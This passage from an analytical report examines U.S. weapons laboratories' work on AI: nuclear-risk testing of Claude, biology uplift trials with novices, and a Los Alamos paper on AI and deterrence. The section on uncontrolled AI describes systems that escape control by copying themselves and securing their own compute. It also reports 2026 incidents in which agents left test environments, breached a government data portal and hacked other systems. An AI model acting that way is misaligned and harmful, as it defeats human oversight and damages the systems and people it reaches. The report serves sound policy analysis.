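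Deploying a model in a laboratory is different from testing whether it could help a terrorist. Scientists using the model for their own work may well notice a surprisingly good answer about weapons, but the announcement did not require them to look for such answers or report them.

Nuclear experts could still test other companies' models through the Commerce Department, whose 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI allow classified testing. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed in August 2024 to let the AI Safety Institute test their models for national security risks before release. The White House's voluntary testing framework is another possible route. According to CBS News, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September 2026 that the company had submitted its Astra model for review and called the process "productive". But participants do not have to publish results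 or disclose that they took part. Outsiders cannot tell whether any of these reviews included nuclear questions.

Anthropic offered its method to competitors through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose other members include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A company spokesperson told FedScoop that others could easily implement the tool. It is unclear whether any have. The offer matters because a filter on Claude doesn't cover other companies' chatbots. The filter would not help with open-weight models, because people who run them on their own computers can leave it out.

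### Did the work survive 2026?

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles catastrophic risks, with a version that no longer covered radiological and nuclear risks. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, noted that the company gave no explanation and suggested that it might now consider such risks unlikely to lead to catastrophe. If so, the NNSA results may have contributed to that view, but outsiders cannot confirm this.

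Three days later the Trump administration told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (2026). The dispute was over military use of Claude, not nuclear testing. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude to fire weapons without human involvement or for mass surveillance of Americans, while the Defense Department insisted on being free to use it for any lawful purpose. The department designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and agencies had six months to phase out its products.

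The order put NNSA in an awkward position, because its experts cannot test Claude without running it. In early March, an agency spokesperson said that DOE was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology" (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). The outcome of the review does not appear to be public.

Other agencies kept working with Anthropic, so the dispute had evidently not ended all technical cooperation. In June a U.S. official told the Associated Press that the company and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Mythos model to look for weaknesses in sensitive government computer systems, and that it found some within hours (NDTV, *Anthropic's Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities In Classified US Government Systems*). The same month, the administration ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its newest models.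 The search for software flaws does not show whether NNSA was still asking Claude about warheads.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, has long sections on biology, chemistry and hacking but none on nuclear weapons. The testing may have stopped, or Anthropic may only have no longer had to report on a risk that its policy had dropped. The earlier card contained no nuclear results even while the partnership was active, so the omission doesn't show which explanation is right.

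If NNSA has stopped testing, no published presidential order requires it to resume, and the agency may no longer know what some of the most capable models on the market can do. Anthropic could keep running the classifier without NNSA's help. Updating it would be harder, because the company relied on NNSA's experts to decide which questions were concerning, and they drew up their list after testing models that are now two years old.

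## What did Los Alamos find when beginners used AI in a biology laboratory?

Los Alamos gave ten employees with no laboratory experience a harmless genetic engineering task. The five who could use ChatGPT did slightly better than the five who had only the internet, but ten people are too few to show that ChatGPT was the reason. Unlike NNSA's nuclear tests, this experiment is public, including each participant's results. Larger trials have since found that AI helps beginners a great deal with biology on a computer but, so far, much less with laboratory work.

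### Why a weapons laboratory has biologists

In the 1940s the Atomic Energy Commission set up health research units in its wartime laboratories to study how radiation affects living things. Los Alamos National Laboratory later counted more than 400 scientists in its bioscience research. Some physicists there moved into biology, including Walter Goad, who started a database of published DNA sequences with colleagues in 1979. It grew into GenBank, which biologists around the world still use. After letters containing anthrax killed five people in 2001, Los Alamos biologists helped with the response.

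Many people at universities and companies have similar skills, so Los Alamos has a weaker claim to this work than to testing for nuclear risks.

### The partnership with OpenAI

On July 10, 2024, Los Alamos and OpenAI announced that they would test how well GPT-4o, then OpenAI's newest model, could help people with physical laboratory work. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) said the tests would support Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The laboratory had also set up a group to study AI risks and threats.

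Earlier studies had mostly asked people to write plans. In one, OpenAI gave GPT-4 to some of its 100 participants and tested how well they answered questions about creating biological threats. GPT-4 improved their answers mildly at most, and the improvement was not statistically significant, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026). OpenAI (2024) acknowledged that written tests don't measure all of the skill involved. Someone may easily list the steps of mass spectrometry, a method of identifying molecules by their mass, but be unable to carry them out with real samples. GPT-4o could also process images and speech, so a confused user might point a camera at the bench and ask what to do next.

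OpenAI planned to test both experts and novices, on tasks that might include growing cells and separating them in a centrifuge. Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues (2024), in *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks*, called the project one of a handful of such efforts and argued that governments needed to do much more. The study Los Alamos eventually published tested only ten beginners and no experts, on one task, using a different model.

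The researchers changed the model because the first one worked badly. Early volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that handled video, speech and text. Some found the camera hard to set up or disliked the voice, and most ended up relying on written instructions. Its instructions also kept including a step to press a red button on machines that had none. This problem seemed to go away when the researchers switched to ChatGPT o1, a model that reasons through a problem before answering, and its "deep research" mode, which searches the web and writes a long report. Users then complained that reading the long answers slowed their work.

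### Ten beginners and a harmless protein

Romero-Severson and colleagues split the ten employees at random into two equal groups. Everyone received the same instructions, materials and equipment. They had to get *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium, to make proinsulin, which the human body turns into insulin. The work took three days:

1. Put a ring of DNA carrying the proinsulin gene into the bacteria, and grow them overnight on a plate with an antibiotic that kills any bacteria without the new DNA.
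2. Pick a surviving colony, grow it to the right density and add a chemical that switches the gene on.
3. Let the bacteria grow further and collect them, so that the researchers could look for proinsulin by mass spectrometry.

The techniques resemble some that a malicious person might need, but the materials are safe. Participants worked separately while staff watched, and those who failed could try again.

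| | Internet only | ChatGPT o1 plus internet |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt, passed day 1 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| First attempt, passed day 2 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 5 |
| First attempt, passed day 3 | 1 of 1 | 3 of 3 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Proinsulin confirmed | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The paper's text is inconsistent about how many of the five internet users finished within two attempts. It gives the total as three but describes only two successes, one on the first attempt and one on the second. The paper's list of individual results shows that three finished. Mass spectrometry then found proinsulin in only two of their three samples, and in three of the four samples from the ChatGPT group.

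The researchers had defined success as detecting proinsulin, so the fairest final count is three successes among the ChatGPT users against two among the others. The same standard reduces the first-attempt result from three against one to two against one, because one of the three ChatGPT users who finished on the first attempt had no detectable proinsulin.

### Why the result settles little

Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small groups, shows how easily chance could produce the first-attempt result. Suppose ChatGPT made no difference, and the same four people would have finished whichever group they were in. There are 210 ways to choose four people out of ten. In 55 of them, three or more of the four are in the ChatGPT group, and in another 55, three or more are in the internet group. A gap at least as large as the real one would therefore arise by chance with probability

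*p* = (55 + 55) ÷ 210 ≈ 0.52

Researchers usually call a result significant when *p* is below 0.05. For the final score of three against two, *p* is 1, because five successes cannot be divided more evenly between two groups. With only five people in each group, the gap needed to be at least four people to reach significance. Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledge that their study was too small to reach it.

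Experts in the room also complicate the comparison, because they briefly helped participants who got stuck, for example with wording another prompt. If the internet users got stuck more often, this help would have made ChatGPT's benefit look smaller. But help with prompts also gave the ChatGPT group support that a person working alone would lack. The second attempts differed too, since two internet users resumed at day two while the other participants started again from day one.

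The task was also too easy. An experiment can show uplift only if most people fail without AI, but three of the five people who used the internet without AI finished. Finding a task that is both hard enough and realistic would take a huge number of trial runs, so the researchers suggest making an ordinary task harder by setting a deadline, withholding materials or mislabeling samples.

### Should researchers watch or count?

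Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that future studies should record in detail how people use the AI model and what mistakes they make, rather than aim mainly for statistical significance. They think people differ too much in aptitude and motivation, success is too hard to measure, and regulators do not currently need a single yes-or-no answer. The imaginary red button is their best example of why such detail is useful. If false instructions about equipment confuse beginners, a developer might reduce the danger by making its model refuse to explain how to operate specific machines.

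The researchers learned about the red button by watching the beginners, and a table of passes and failures would not have shown it. But the problem seemed to disappear when the model changed, so observations like this can go out of date as quickly as statistics. The proposed refusal might also achieve little, because someone whose chatbot refused to explain a centrifuge could watch a video about it. In a larger trial the same year, beginners with and without AI named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

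Differences between people are a reason to use larger groups, because random assignment tends to even them out as groups grow. If the true success rates were 20% without AI and 60% with it, each group would need only 20 to 30 people for about an 80% chance of a significant result.

The researchers' own rule of thumb requires more people than that. They suggest having about 100 people use the AI model if a determined attacker has a 1% chance of giving up after each failure, so that the study can detect successes that happen about 1% of the time. With 100 people, the chance of seeing at least one such success is still only 63%. Raising it to 95% would take about 300 people.

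AI companies also have to decide whether they need stronger protections, as Anthropic does with its warning levels for biology. Watching people work can show how a model helps them, but the companies also need to know how much it helps.

The paper's final recommendation is more convincing. Researchers would run one or more large laboratory trials, perhaps through a consortium, to find exactly where AI helps, and then use those findings to build automated tests for every new model. The trials would need careful observation and enough participants to tell real help from luck.

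### A bolder version in the newsletter

Los Alamos National Laboratory described the experiment more confidently in July 2025, five months before the paper appeared. Its newsletter item *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025) said the findings "show ways AI can uplift the skills of novice actors", for both good and potentially malicious purposes. The paper says only that the results are "consistent with" uplift, and they are equally consistent with no uplift.

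The newsletter did not mention that there were only ten participants or that some succeeded without AI. It also said they learned to "produce and purify insulin", but they made proinsulin, and the task ended before any purification. An official who read only the newsletter could easily have thought that a weapons laboratory had demonstrated a danger.

Los Alamos paid for the study from its internal research fund, while OpenAI provided technical advice and access to its models. Both had some interest in making the partnership look important. The paper's cautious conclusions are more credible because stronger ones would have served that interest better.

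### A trial with 153 beginners

Active Site, a research nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran a much larger experiment in the summer of 2025, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It assigned 76 beginners to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology questions. Participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions. They received objectives but no protocols, and the scientists who judged their samples did not know who had used AI.

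The three core tasks stood in for the main steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus that cannot reproduce by itself. Active Site reported these success rates:

| Task | Internet only | AI plus internet |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
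| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 7% | 5% |

Only five internet users and four AI users completed all three core tasks. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI makes success less likely, to 2.62. AI users also got further through the intermediate steps.

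This is good evidence against a very large effect, but the trial could have missed a moderate one. The team had expected 19% of internet users and 40% of AI users to finish the core tasks. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The trial weakens the argument that large studies are impractical, but it also shows that they are slow. It cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to METR (2026), an AI testing organization with a researcher on the team. Four new frontier models came out during the trial. METR's researcher proposes repeating such trials about twice a year and using quicker computer-based tests in between.

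The result surprised forecasters, who had predicted that 27% of AI users would finish the core tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that they also estimated a human-caused outbreak would be only twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold uplift in laboratory success.

### Beginners do far better on a computer

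AI helped beginners much more with computer-based tasks than with physical laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people eight sets of computer-based problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. People with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. Those with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets for which expert scores were available, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

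The models often scored higher alone than beginners did when using them. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that on 322 virology troubleshooting questions, experts averaged 22%, beginners with AI averaged 28%, and the latest models alone scored 55% to 61%. The beginners evidently failed to get, or to recognize, the best answers their models could give.

Chan and colleagues warn against comparing effect sizes from such different studies, and the Active Site results do not fit very well with the idea that AI supplies the knowledge while beginners' poor manual skills keep others safe. Growing human cells requires sterile technique and a practiced eye, yet more than half of the internet users managed it. Far fewer people succeeded at assembling DNA, where they first had to work out which pieces to join and how.

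Researchers from RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, reviewed the AI users' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to see what went wrong with the DNA task. The original analysis counted 56 people as having requested the right materials, but many of them had ordered several pieces of DNA and then used the wrong ones (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). Only 29 ended up with a combination of pieces and a method that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 succeeded.

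Not all 56 participants started with a workable plan, so the success rate for the hands-on part was up to 41%, rather than the 21% calculated across all 56. People who chose correctly may have been more capable in general, so better advice would not necessarily have brought everyone else up to 41%. Still, bad advice from the models was clearly part of the problem. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better.

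Their analysis is a good example of the close observation the Los Alamos team recommended. It also needed dozens of participants, since five transcripts could not have shown how common each mistake was.

Some practical skills in biology take much longer to learn than others. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) estimate that a beginner can learn to handle a pipette in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs years to learn to diagnose a failure that no manual describes. They argue that the simplest route to a biological weapon requires only the basic skills. They are SecureBio scientists making a judgment from their own laboratory experience, and the low completion rates in Active Site's trial give some reason to doubt it. But the trial lasted only eight weeks, and a determined person could practice for longer.

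### The models are already old

OpenAI released o1 in 2024, and the models in Active Site's trial date from mid-2025, so both studies are better guides to what those models could do than to the current risk. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 routine tasks in interpreting raw experimental data, with results for GPT-6 Astra, a far more capable model than o1. Better interpretation could help with the troubleshooting that beginners find hardest, but measuring how much it helps would require a new trial with people at the bench.

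The UK government's AI Security Institute has reported more worrying results than Los Alamos or Active Site. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, the institute found in 2025 that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus. The institute also reported that novices had succeeded at hard laboratory tasks in its internal studies. Their success with AI does not prove that they needed it, since internet users at Los Alamos succeeded without it.

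Some laboratories now need fewer skilled workers. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into molecular biology experiments and run the equipment. People still built the laboratory, prepared its chemicals and dealt with some breakdowns, and its demonstrations did not involve living cells. Turner notes that the work does not show a novice could do anything dangerous there. But a trial that measures how well beginners handle a pipette would miss the risk from someone who can have a machine do the pipetting.

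## What do Los Alamos scientists recommend for national security?

In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) think that many of the defenses the United States is now buying will stop working as AI improves. They want the weapons laboratories to build a large computing facility for finding new threats before rivals do. Their case is strongest for problems where a computer can easily check an answer, and weakest where somebody has to build something.

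Nicholas Generous worked in Los Alamos's National Security AI Office, and Brian Cook in its Center for National Security and International Studies. Both offices funded the paper. Jason Pruet, the third author, was a guest scientist who had directed the AI Office earlier that year. The AI Office coordinates the laboratory's many AI projects, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *A National AI Initiative to Solve Key Challenges in Security and Science* (2026). The paper is the fullest public statement by Los Alamos scientists on AI and defense, but it presents its authors' views, not government policy.

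### Two clocks out of step

The Pentagon expects the F-35 fighter, its next land-based missile and the Columbia-class submarine to serve until late this century. Ordering such long-lived weapons is partly a bet on how fast science will advance, because a breakthrough in sensors or missiles could make them obsolete. Generous and colleagues describe defense projects and scientific progress as two clocks that planners have assumed will stay in step, and they argue that AI will speed up only scientific progress.

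They imagine an analyst in 2010 or 2015 trying to forecast three results that AI had produced by about 2023:

- **Protein structures.** The best predictions for the hardest proteins went from 14% accuracy in 1994 to 32% in 2016. At that pace, the accuracy of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold would have arrived in the 2070s.
- **Weather simulation.** An AI model called FourCastNet ran about 45,000 times as fast as traditional methods. If computers double in speed every 18 months, a gain of that size takes about 23 years, so it would have arrived around 2045.
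- **New materials.** AI predicted nearly 400,000 stable compounds. Researchers had been finding about 2,500 a year, so the same number would have taken them 160 years.

The examples show that forecasters can be wrong by decades, but they are less helpful for predicting new weapons. FourCastNet learned from decades of global weather records, while the record of nuclear tests is much smaller and ended in 1992. After a compound is predicted, someone also still has to make it and find a use for it.

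The two clocks also leave out the time it takes to build things. If AI helped China design a much better submarine detector, China would still have to manufacture it and install it across an ocean, and other governments might notice. The argument works better for cyberattacks, where there is little to build.

Generous and colleagues open with weaker evidence, a website's report that the best AI model had an IQ of 121. Psychologists can estimate a person's general ability from a set of puzzles because people who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at others. This pattern need not hold for an AI model, which may solve the puzzles but fail at a simple office task.

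### A million dollars or thirty cents

The paper's main economic argument is about problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. One example is factoring, which means finding the prime numbers that multiply to give a larger number. Anyone who finds the factors can check them by multiplying. Some widely used codes are secure only because factoring very large numbers is so slow.

Suppose a very efficient team of six mathematicians, each earning $20,000 a month, produces one promising idea for a faster method every year. That idea costs $1.44 million in salaries, which the paper rounds to about a million. Generous and colleagues estimate that AI agents (models that carry out a series of steps by themselves) could generate and test a thousand new methods in a few minutes for a few hundred dollars, or 30 cents per method if the total is $300.

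If *p* is the chance that the team's idea works and *q* is the chance that one AI attempt works, the AI search costs less per success when

*q* ÷ *p* > 0.30 ÷ 1,440,000, or about 1 in 4.8 million

If the team's idea has a one in 1,000 chance of working, the AI search is better value even if it succeeds only once in 4.8 billion attempts. The paper compares this kind of search to strip-mining. It concludes that strategic advantage may soon depend less on rare experts and more on computing power and the energy to run it.

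This depends heavily on the cost of checking. The paper's other examples include detecting submarines and designing shaped charges, which are explosives that focus their blast. A computer can reject many bad designs for these, but eventually someone has to run a detailed simulation or a physical test. The table adds two illustrative checking costs to both the human and AI sides.

| Extra cost of checking one idea | Cost of one AI attempt | AI is cheaper if an attempt is at least this likely to work, relative to the team's idea |
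|---|---|---|
| None | $0.30 | 1 in 4.8 million |
| $1,000 | about $1,000 | 1 in 1,440 |
| $100,000 | about $100,000 | 1 in 15 |

The attempts also have to differ from each other, because a thousand variations on one mistaken approach are worth little more than one attempt. If there is no fast way to factor on an ordinary computer, *q* is zero and any money spent on the search is wasted.

The low price is in some tension with the paper's conclusion about computing power. At 30 cents each, 50,000 attempts a week would cost $15,000, which a criminal gang could afford. A supercomputer gives a government a real advantage only when each attempt takes a lot of computing, in which case the savings over human experts are smaller.

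Events in 2026 made the basic idea much more credible. In October, Alman and Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, which gave faster methods for two problems that many computer scientists had assumed allowed no substantial improvement. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, which the two researchers simplified and strengthened. In November, Khanna, Putterman and Song solved a decades-old problem about finding the cheapest way to connect a network. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson quoted them on his blog as writing that AI had entirely generated the main ideas.

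AI can evidently find methods that specialists have missed for decades, which was still speculative when Generous and colleagues wrote. But both results are proofs, which people or computers can check without building anything, and neither breaks a code. The practical gain can also be tiny. For the 3SUM problem, the number of steps for *n* items falls from roughly *n*² to *n* to the power 1.9992, a saving of less than 2% for a billion items. The 30 cents also excludes the time experts spent verifying and rewriting the AI's work.

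### Threats from small groups

Easier access to expertise would help small groups as well as governments. Generous and colleagues concede that AI does not yet seem to let an individual or small group threaten the country's survival, but they point to convincing fake videos, early signs that AI could help create dangerous pathogens, and AI's ability to persuade people.

The evidence on persuasion comes from a Swiss group's secret experiment on Reddit, in which AI changed strongly held opinions about 15% of the time. The paper says this is more than enough to change the outcome of some elections. However, the experiment used a forum where people invite others to change their minds, which most voters have not done. For pathogens, the paper cites a commentary by Pannu and colleagues that warns of the risk but does not demonstrate it. Los Alamos's own biology study was too small to show whether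 AI had helped.

The scientists acknowledge that they have not found a satisfactory response. They discuss preparing medical countermeasures, adding model protections and making it harder for dangerous groups to get what they need. But governments rarely pay in advance for protection against threats that may never appear, and users often get around model protections. Open-weight models are also close behind the best private ones, and the United States cannot control what other countries release. This is one of the more persuasive parts of the paper because the scientists do not claim that their proposed facility would solve the problem.

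### How deterrence could fail

Deterrence means discouraging an attack by threatening a response that would do the attacker more harm than the attack could gain it. In 2018 Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a weapons laboratory, held a workshop on whether governments would have to rethink nuclear deterrence by the end of the following decade (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, *Assessing Strategic Effects of Artificial Intelligence*). In January 2024 the laboratory brought together more than 50 people from government, the military, universities and elsewhere to discuss AI's military and economic uses (Buchanan, Christenson and colleagues, 2024, *Techno-Optimism, Geopolitics, and the Future of AI*).

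Generous and colleagues describe four ways AI could make deterrence fail. In the first, a rival finds a way to stop the United States from striking back, for example by locating its missile submarines. Replacing old systems would be too slow. Construction of the first Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and even modest changes to a warhead typically take ten years.

The paper recommends preparing many different ways of attacking, including some that the United States has developed but chosen not to deploy. A rival that disabled one would still face the others. The paper acknowledges that this could start a destabilizing arms race. That is a serious drawback, because Russia or China might see a growing set of secret weapons as preparation for a first strike.

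The second failure is that nobody can tell who attacked. Satellites detect missile launches, and scientists can analyze the debris of a nuclear explosion for clues to its origin. A cyberattack or a slow-acting disease may leave much weaker evidence, and AI could fabricate evidence against someone else.

The third risk is that a crisis escalates. If governments believe that a lead of a few months in AI is decisive, one of them may attack another's data centers. It is unclear how a government would respond to such an attack, or whether AI companies and their scientists would be lawful targets in a war. Generous and colleagues recommend international norms, confidence-building measures and possibly treaties, but they do not explain how governments would verify compliance. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) also finds a significant gap in American strategy here and proposes public commitments to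 respond to theft or sabotage of US AI systems.

### An adversary that cannot be threatened

In the fourth case, the adversary is an AI system that has escaped human control. Deterrence works on an adversary that understands a threat and cares about the punishment. A system that could copy itself and secure its own computers and electricity might have no reason to fear sanctions or prosecution, and bombing one data center might not stop it. Generous and colleagues consider this scenario possibly unlikely in the near term but serious enough to prepare for. They recommend three kinds of preparation, all of which they think would need legislation.

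The government would monitor for such systems alongside the AI companies. It would also study them in conditions as realistic as possible on an "air-gapped" computer, which has no connection to other networks. Because a perfectly isolated computer is not very realistic, the researchers would have to build a convincing imitation of the outside world.

The second recommendation is better operational security, which means keeping useful information from an adversary. AI models learn from public text, which includes research on how to detect misbehaving AI. The paper compares publishing such research to handing over war plans. Its own recommendations are also on the open internet, where future models can learn from them. But secrecy would prevent outside researchers from finding weaknesses in the detection methods.

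Finally, they want dedicated teams with resources already in place in case a malicious AI escapes control. The paper does not say who would lead these teams or what they would be allowed to shut down.

AI agents left their test environments in 2026. Fortune reported in October that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. In June, one of them breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age. Later that month, a research model gained limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic had also disclosed that agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems.

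The delay in telling Australia is a good argument for the monitoring that Generous and colleagues want. The incidents are a weaker argument for federal response teams, because OpenAI could still pause its own models. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company says it can now stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order, much faster than any government team could arrive. A team would be more useful if someone had stolen a model, or if the model was running on computers its developer did not control.

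### The AI Factory for Defense Science

The paper's largest proposal is an "AI Factory for Defense Science", a data center with enough computing power to run huge numbers of AI agents on military problems. The chip company Nvidia popularized the term "AI factory" for a data center built to run AI. Some agents would look for ways an enemy could defeat American defenses, and others would develop new capabilities. The laboratories could also use the data center to examine a powerful new model in the short period before similar ones became widespread.

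Generous and colleagues reasonably argue that no theory can predict what 100,000 agents working together on a supercomputer might discover, so the only way to find out is to try. But they also guess that adversaries are already using such agents, or soon will, to generate and evaluate "tens of thousands of breakthroughs" in military technology each week. They offer no evidence for this figure, and presumably nearly all of those ideas would fail.

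The scientists also recommend some cheaper steps. They say the laboratories have so far failed to explain the danger clearly enough and should do it better. They also want the laboratories to use AI in far more of their daily work and to have a separate internal organization, protected from the usual rules and habits, that would try new methods.

Los Alamos already had part of what the paper describes. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that its Venado supercomputer had moved to a classified network in 2025 and was running OpenAI's o3 model by August. Three months later, Generous and colleagues wrote that the country had little ability to use the most powerful models for a broad range of defense needs. That could still have been true, since Venado was one machine shared by three laboratories, but the gap was already narrowing.

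It has narrowed further since. *How the Artificial Intelligence Technology Lab at Los Alamos will spark innovation* (2026) describes a center the laboratory opened in February 2026, where AI specialists work with other scientists. The center resembles the separate organization in the paper, although the laboratory does not connect the two. Los Alamos is also getting two more supercomputers, Mission and Vision, which its director told the Albuquerque Journal are expected in late 2026 or early 2027. Los Alamos and Sandia will lead 13 projects in DOE's $5 billion Genesis Mission, on subjects such as fusion, nuclear fuel and critical minerals (Horwath, 2026, *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission*). These developments give the laboratories more AI to work with, but do not show that anyone has adopted the plan for a mass search for threats.

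### Who benefits from the proposal?

Two Los Alamos offices paid for a paper that recommends a major new facility for laboratories like Los Alamos. The laboratory's government affairs staff similarly request "sustained investment" in its capabilities in their August 2026 factsheet. Former laboratory director Charles McMillan told a Senate forum that the country must lead in AI or risk falling behind (McMillan, 2023, *AI an Essential National Security Asset*).

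The argument may still be right despite this interest, since Los Alamos has secure computers and people who can judge whether a new weapon design would work. But the paper does not compare its proposal with alternatives, even though its most detailed example is about breaking codes, the National Security Agency's specialty. That agency also has mathematicians and secret computers, and might do that part of the work better.

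Laboratory experts have also suggested a narrower approach. An NNSA office that works on nuclear security abroad consulted 15 of them about its role in AI. The resulting white paper, from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (2026), says each agency should identify where it can contribute given its mission and expertise. Under that approach, the weapons laboratories would concentrate on nuclear weapons and leave much of the rest to others.

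A more fundamental objection is that a machine built to find new threats might create them. If it found a practical way to break a common code, the government could warn people and replace the code. If it found a cheap new weapon with no good defense, the main result would be a dangerous design that a spy could steal from a government computer. Foreign governments might also learn of the search and start their own. Generous and colleagues discuss the risk of an arms race when they recommend new ways of attacking, but not when they discuss the factory.

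Biden's 2023 order allowed DOE to develop its AI tests only to guard against threats. The AI Factory would have no such limit, since it would also develop new military capabilities. A safer version could start with problems where a discovery would clearly help the defender, such as weak codes and software flaws. It could also require outside approval before agents searched for anything resembling a biological weapon.

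### Less alarm among colleagues

Other scientists at Los Alamos sound much calmer. Joshua Keating visited in January 2026 for Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. Geoff Fairchild, deputy director of the National Security AI Office, told him he had no "p(doom)", an estimate of the chance that AI leads to a global catastrophe. Fairchild doubted that most of his colleagues had one either, and said, "We don't talk about it." Bob Webster, the deputy director for weapons, rejected the idea that the lab was building Skynet, the AI that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films. Alex Scheinker, a physicist who uses AI to run a particle accelerator, called it "just more math".

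Fairchild's office helped pay for a paper on uncontrolled AI, and its authors thank him for discussing the ideas with them. That makes his remark surprising, but an office can prepare for a risk without estimating its probability. Still, the concerns in the paper are not widely shared at the laboratory. Teun van der Weij, who quoted the interviews on the forum LessWrong, took them as a sign that at least some staff are unconcerned about catastrophic AI risk. One reader replied that most of the relevant information was probably classified, and that officials had chosen what to tell the public.

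The views of Earl Lawrence, now the AI Office's chief scientist, are closer to the paper's. In Dickman's *What and Why* (2025), he hoped that AI would rapidly advance science but said it also had "scary parts" that Los Alamos understood better than most.

The laboratory's scientists also disagree about whether AI development is an arms race. Los Alamos's factsheet calls it a "pivotal race", but Mike Lang, who now directs the AI Office, told Vox that it was a mistake to see AI as a weapon or its development as an arms race. In Dickman's *Q&A with Jason Pruet* (2025), Pruet said that AI might give nations decisive advantages, but that he was increasingly uncomfortable with seeing it as a traditional arms race. He thought new international agreements might be the only way to manage the risks. The paper he co-wrote eight months later has a few sentences on agreements and much more on computing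 power and new capabilities.

Several Los Alamos scientists doubt that the government could control AI as it once controlled the bomb. Aric Hagberg, who leads computational sciences at the laboratory, told Vox that for the first time on a really big scale, it was not in a leadership role. Fairchild pointed out that only a handful of people understood nuclear energy at first and that governments could tightly control uranium and plutonium, whereas much AI work takes place in the open.

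## Which parts of nuclear governance could work for AI?

Control of a scarce input transfers to AI better than any other part of nuclear governance, although limits on computing would lose their effect much faster than limits on plutonium. Inspectors could probably check chips and data centers, but AI models would be much harder to check. A treaty like the one on nuclear weapons would need a shared interest that the United States and China have not yet shown. Deterrence by sabotage might slow a rival, but it could also start a war.

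### What 43 comparisons found

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz searched academic databases and the web for English-language articles and reports that examined a nuclear case or theory and recommended something for AI. They deal with four problems:

- how societies first respond to a powerful new technology;
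- international security and strategy;
- international institutions and agreements;
- safety rules within one country.

Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project despite its security, so one author concludes that AI developers can't count on secrecy to give them time for safety work at the end. Another group combined models of an arms race and a patent race, and found that spending on safety can increase the danger if it encourages developers to release less mature systems sooner.

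Critics of the comparison usually say that a bomb is a single kind of weapon, whereas AI is general-purpose software that private companies develop. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that the comparison is still useful because nuclear history provides concepts such as deterrence, helps identify policies that are likely to fail, and makes it respectable to discuss radical proposals.

The warnings are the most convincing of these uses, but they depend on similarity more than Hatz acknowledges. Several of the works treat the Baruch Plan of 1946 as a warning because the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. That lesson applies only because Chinese officials could easily see an American plan for AI the same way, so the politics must be similar even though the technologies may differ.

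The argument about radical proposals is weaker. Governments once seriously discussed putting the world's uranium under international control, so they might consider a similar plan for chips, but that is no reason to think it would work. Hatz's selection of papers also favors the comparison, because scholars who saw no lessons in nuclear history had little reason to write one that would qualify.

### Chips in place of plutonium

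Because nuclear material is the main barrier to building a bomb, governments guard existing stocks and restrict exports of equipment that could make more. Advanced chips are the closest equivalent for AI, because developers train frontier models on tens of thousands of them or more, in data centers that are hard to hide.

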